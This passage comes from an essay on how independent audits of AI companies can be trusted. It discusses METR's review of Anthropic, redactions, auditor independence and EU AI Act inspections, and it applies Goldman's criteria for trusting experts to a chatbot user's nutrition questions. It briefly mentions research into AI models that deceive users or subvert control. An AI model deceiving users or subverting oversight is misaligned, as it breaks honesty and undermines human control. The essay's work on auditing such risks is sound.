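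Under this study's terms, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, whereas the October arrangement limits redactions to set categories. The new terms may let METR publish more, but architecture is one of the protected categories, and a company could try to classify much of the technical evidence as architecture. Redaction on this scale was avoidable. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR states that no redacted information mattered to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise.

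Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR could usefully report that the check had not happened, but nobody outside Anthropic learned how the computing power was divided.

### Auditors that a company cannot dismiss

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to restrain it, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that accountants would normally have to withdraw from an audit if they had lived with or dated the people involved.

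The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in September 2026, leaves this problem in place. It includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but a company can apparently keep that pledge with auditors it has chosen, on terms it has negotiated. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its agreements with the four assessors as fulfilling the commitments. Those auditors also have little to audit against. Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the industry still has to develop shared standards for managing the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies' current safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify cleanly.

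Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models without an invitation from their providers, restrict the models' access to the European market and fine the providers. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, 2026), the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company therefore risks much more by withholding evidence from the Commission than from METR, which might respond with written criticism. The Commission's inspectors will still need expertise, however, because they will face the same opaque models as METR.

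### What these audits leave out for ordinary users

Anna could not learn from any of this work whether eggs are bad for her heart. Apollo Research is looking for models that subvert control, Transluce is examining tests for deception, and METR measured the pace of research. A chatbot could pass all of these audits and still be wrong about a tenth of the supplements people ask about, because an honest mistake about nutrition is not a sign of danger.

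If Transluce's audit found that a model deceived its users, Anna would have reason to distrust it on every subject, including food. If it found no deception, that would remove only this reason for doubt, but a headline that a chatbot has "passed an independent audit" could easily make her trust its dietary advice more than the audit justifies.

An audit for Anna would look more like the Michigan study of the sepsis model. The auditors would draw a random sample of real questions about food, have dietitians answer them from clinical trials without seeing the chatbot's answers, and publish the chatbot's error rate for each topic. They would repeat the audit whenever the company changed the model. For questions that no trial has settled, they could report only whether the chatbot says they are unsettled.

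### Who audits the auditors?

Anna would then have to trust the auditors, because she cannot repeat their work. Their report is one more source whose reliability she has to judge. If she needs a second auditor to vouch for them, she needs a third to vouch for the second, and the series has no obvious end. Hardwig noticed the same problem with asking other doctors whether a doctor is competent.

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman considers the closely related problem of a novice who has to choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice can use: the arguments the experts offer, the agreement of other experts, the judgment of people who assess expertise (including those who award credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

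Novices often cannot judge an argument's content, but Goldman thinks they can sometimes see which expert answers the other's objections. Here, they can see that Anthropic did not answer METR with a competing estimate. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Such an admission from the audited company is good evidence because the company had reasons to prefer a different finding.

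Other people's agreement with an expert adds nothing if they merely repeat the expert, as the pastor's congregation did and as a guru's followers do in Goldman's example. Bot Mutiny and Brinsa both report that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, but both got the figure from METR. OpenAI's four assessors will seldom confirm one another's findings, because they examine largely different things.

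The evidence on interest and bias is mixed. METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, but it depends on the company for access and has noted that it could lose that access if it criticizes redactions. One member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. It also criticized Anthropic's reports in May and November.

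An auditor's public criticism of a report is evidence that the auditor is rigorous, because a lenient one would probably have kept quiet. Suppose an auditor is equally likely to be rigorous or lenient, and that a rigorous one exposes a misleading report 80% of the time and a lenient one 10% of the time. If neither criticizes a sound report, a published criticism raises the probability that the auditor is rigorous from 50% to 89%. A favorable review would be much weaker evidence, since both kinds of auditor would give one to a sound report.

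Goldman's account of track records shows most clearly how the regress can stop. A novice cannot judge an astronomer's calculation that an eclipse will occur on a certain date, but on that date she can look up and see whether it happens. Anybody can then check a claim that only experts could assess beforehand. If an expert's predictions keep coming true, and outsiders could not have made them by guessing, the novice has evidence of expertise that does not depend on another expert's word.

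Outsiders can test some of METR's claims this way. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, that should eventually be visible in the models it releases, which outsiders can score without seeing any redacted evidence. METR's estimate that AI caused most of the acceleration is much harder to test this way, because faster progress would look the same from outside whatever caused it.

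Publishing the evidence lets outsiders check an auditor sooner, and Cotra argues for doing so. If evaluators deliver only a verdict, nobody can tell whether they investigated well, and a company can get away with hiring friendly ones. Once the findings are public, other scientists still have to trust that the evaluators aren't lying, but they can judge the evidence for themselves. Cotra made a similar check in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Without seeing the unredacted study, she compared METR's public figures with Anthropic's safety policy and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. Earlier that week, Anthropic had said only, in a securities filing, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

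Published evidence would help Anna in the same way. Suppose the nutrition auditors release all 1,000 questions, the chatbot's answers, their own verdicts and the trials they relied on. Anna's cousin could pick 29 verdicts at random and read the trials behind them. If the auditors had misjudged a tenth of the answers, she would have a 95% chance of picking at least one mistake, which the trials could help her recognize. Any other dietitian could do the same, and users who never opened the report would benefit from these checks. If the auditors released only the error rate, Anna and her cousin would again have to rely on who else trusts the auditors.
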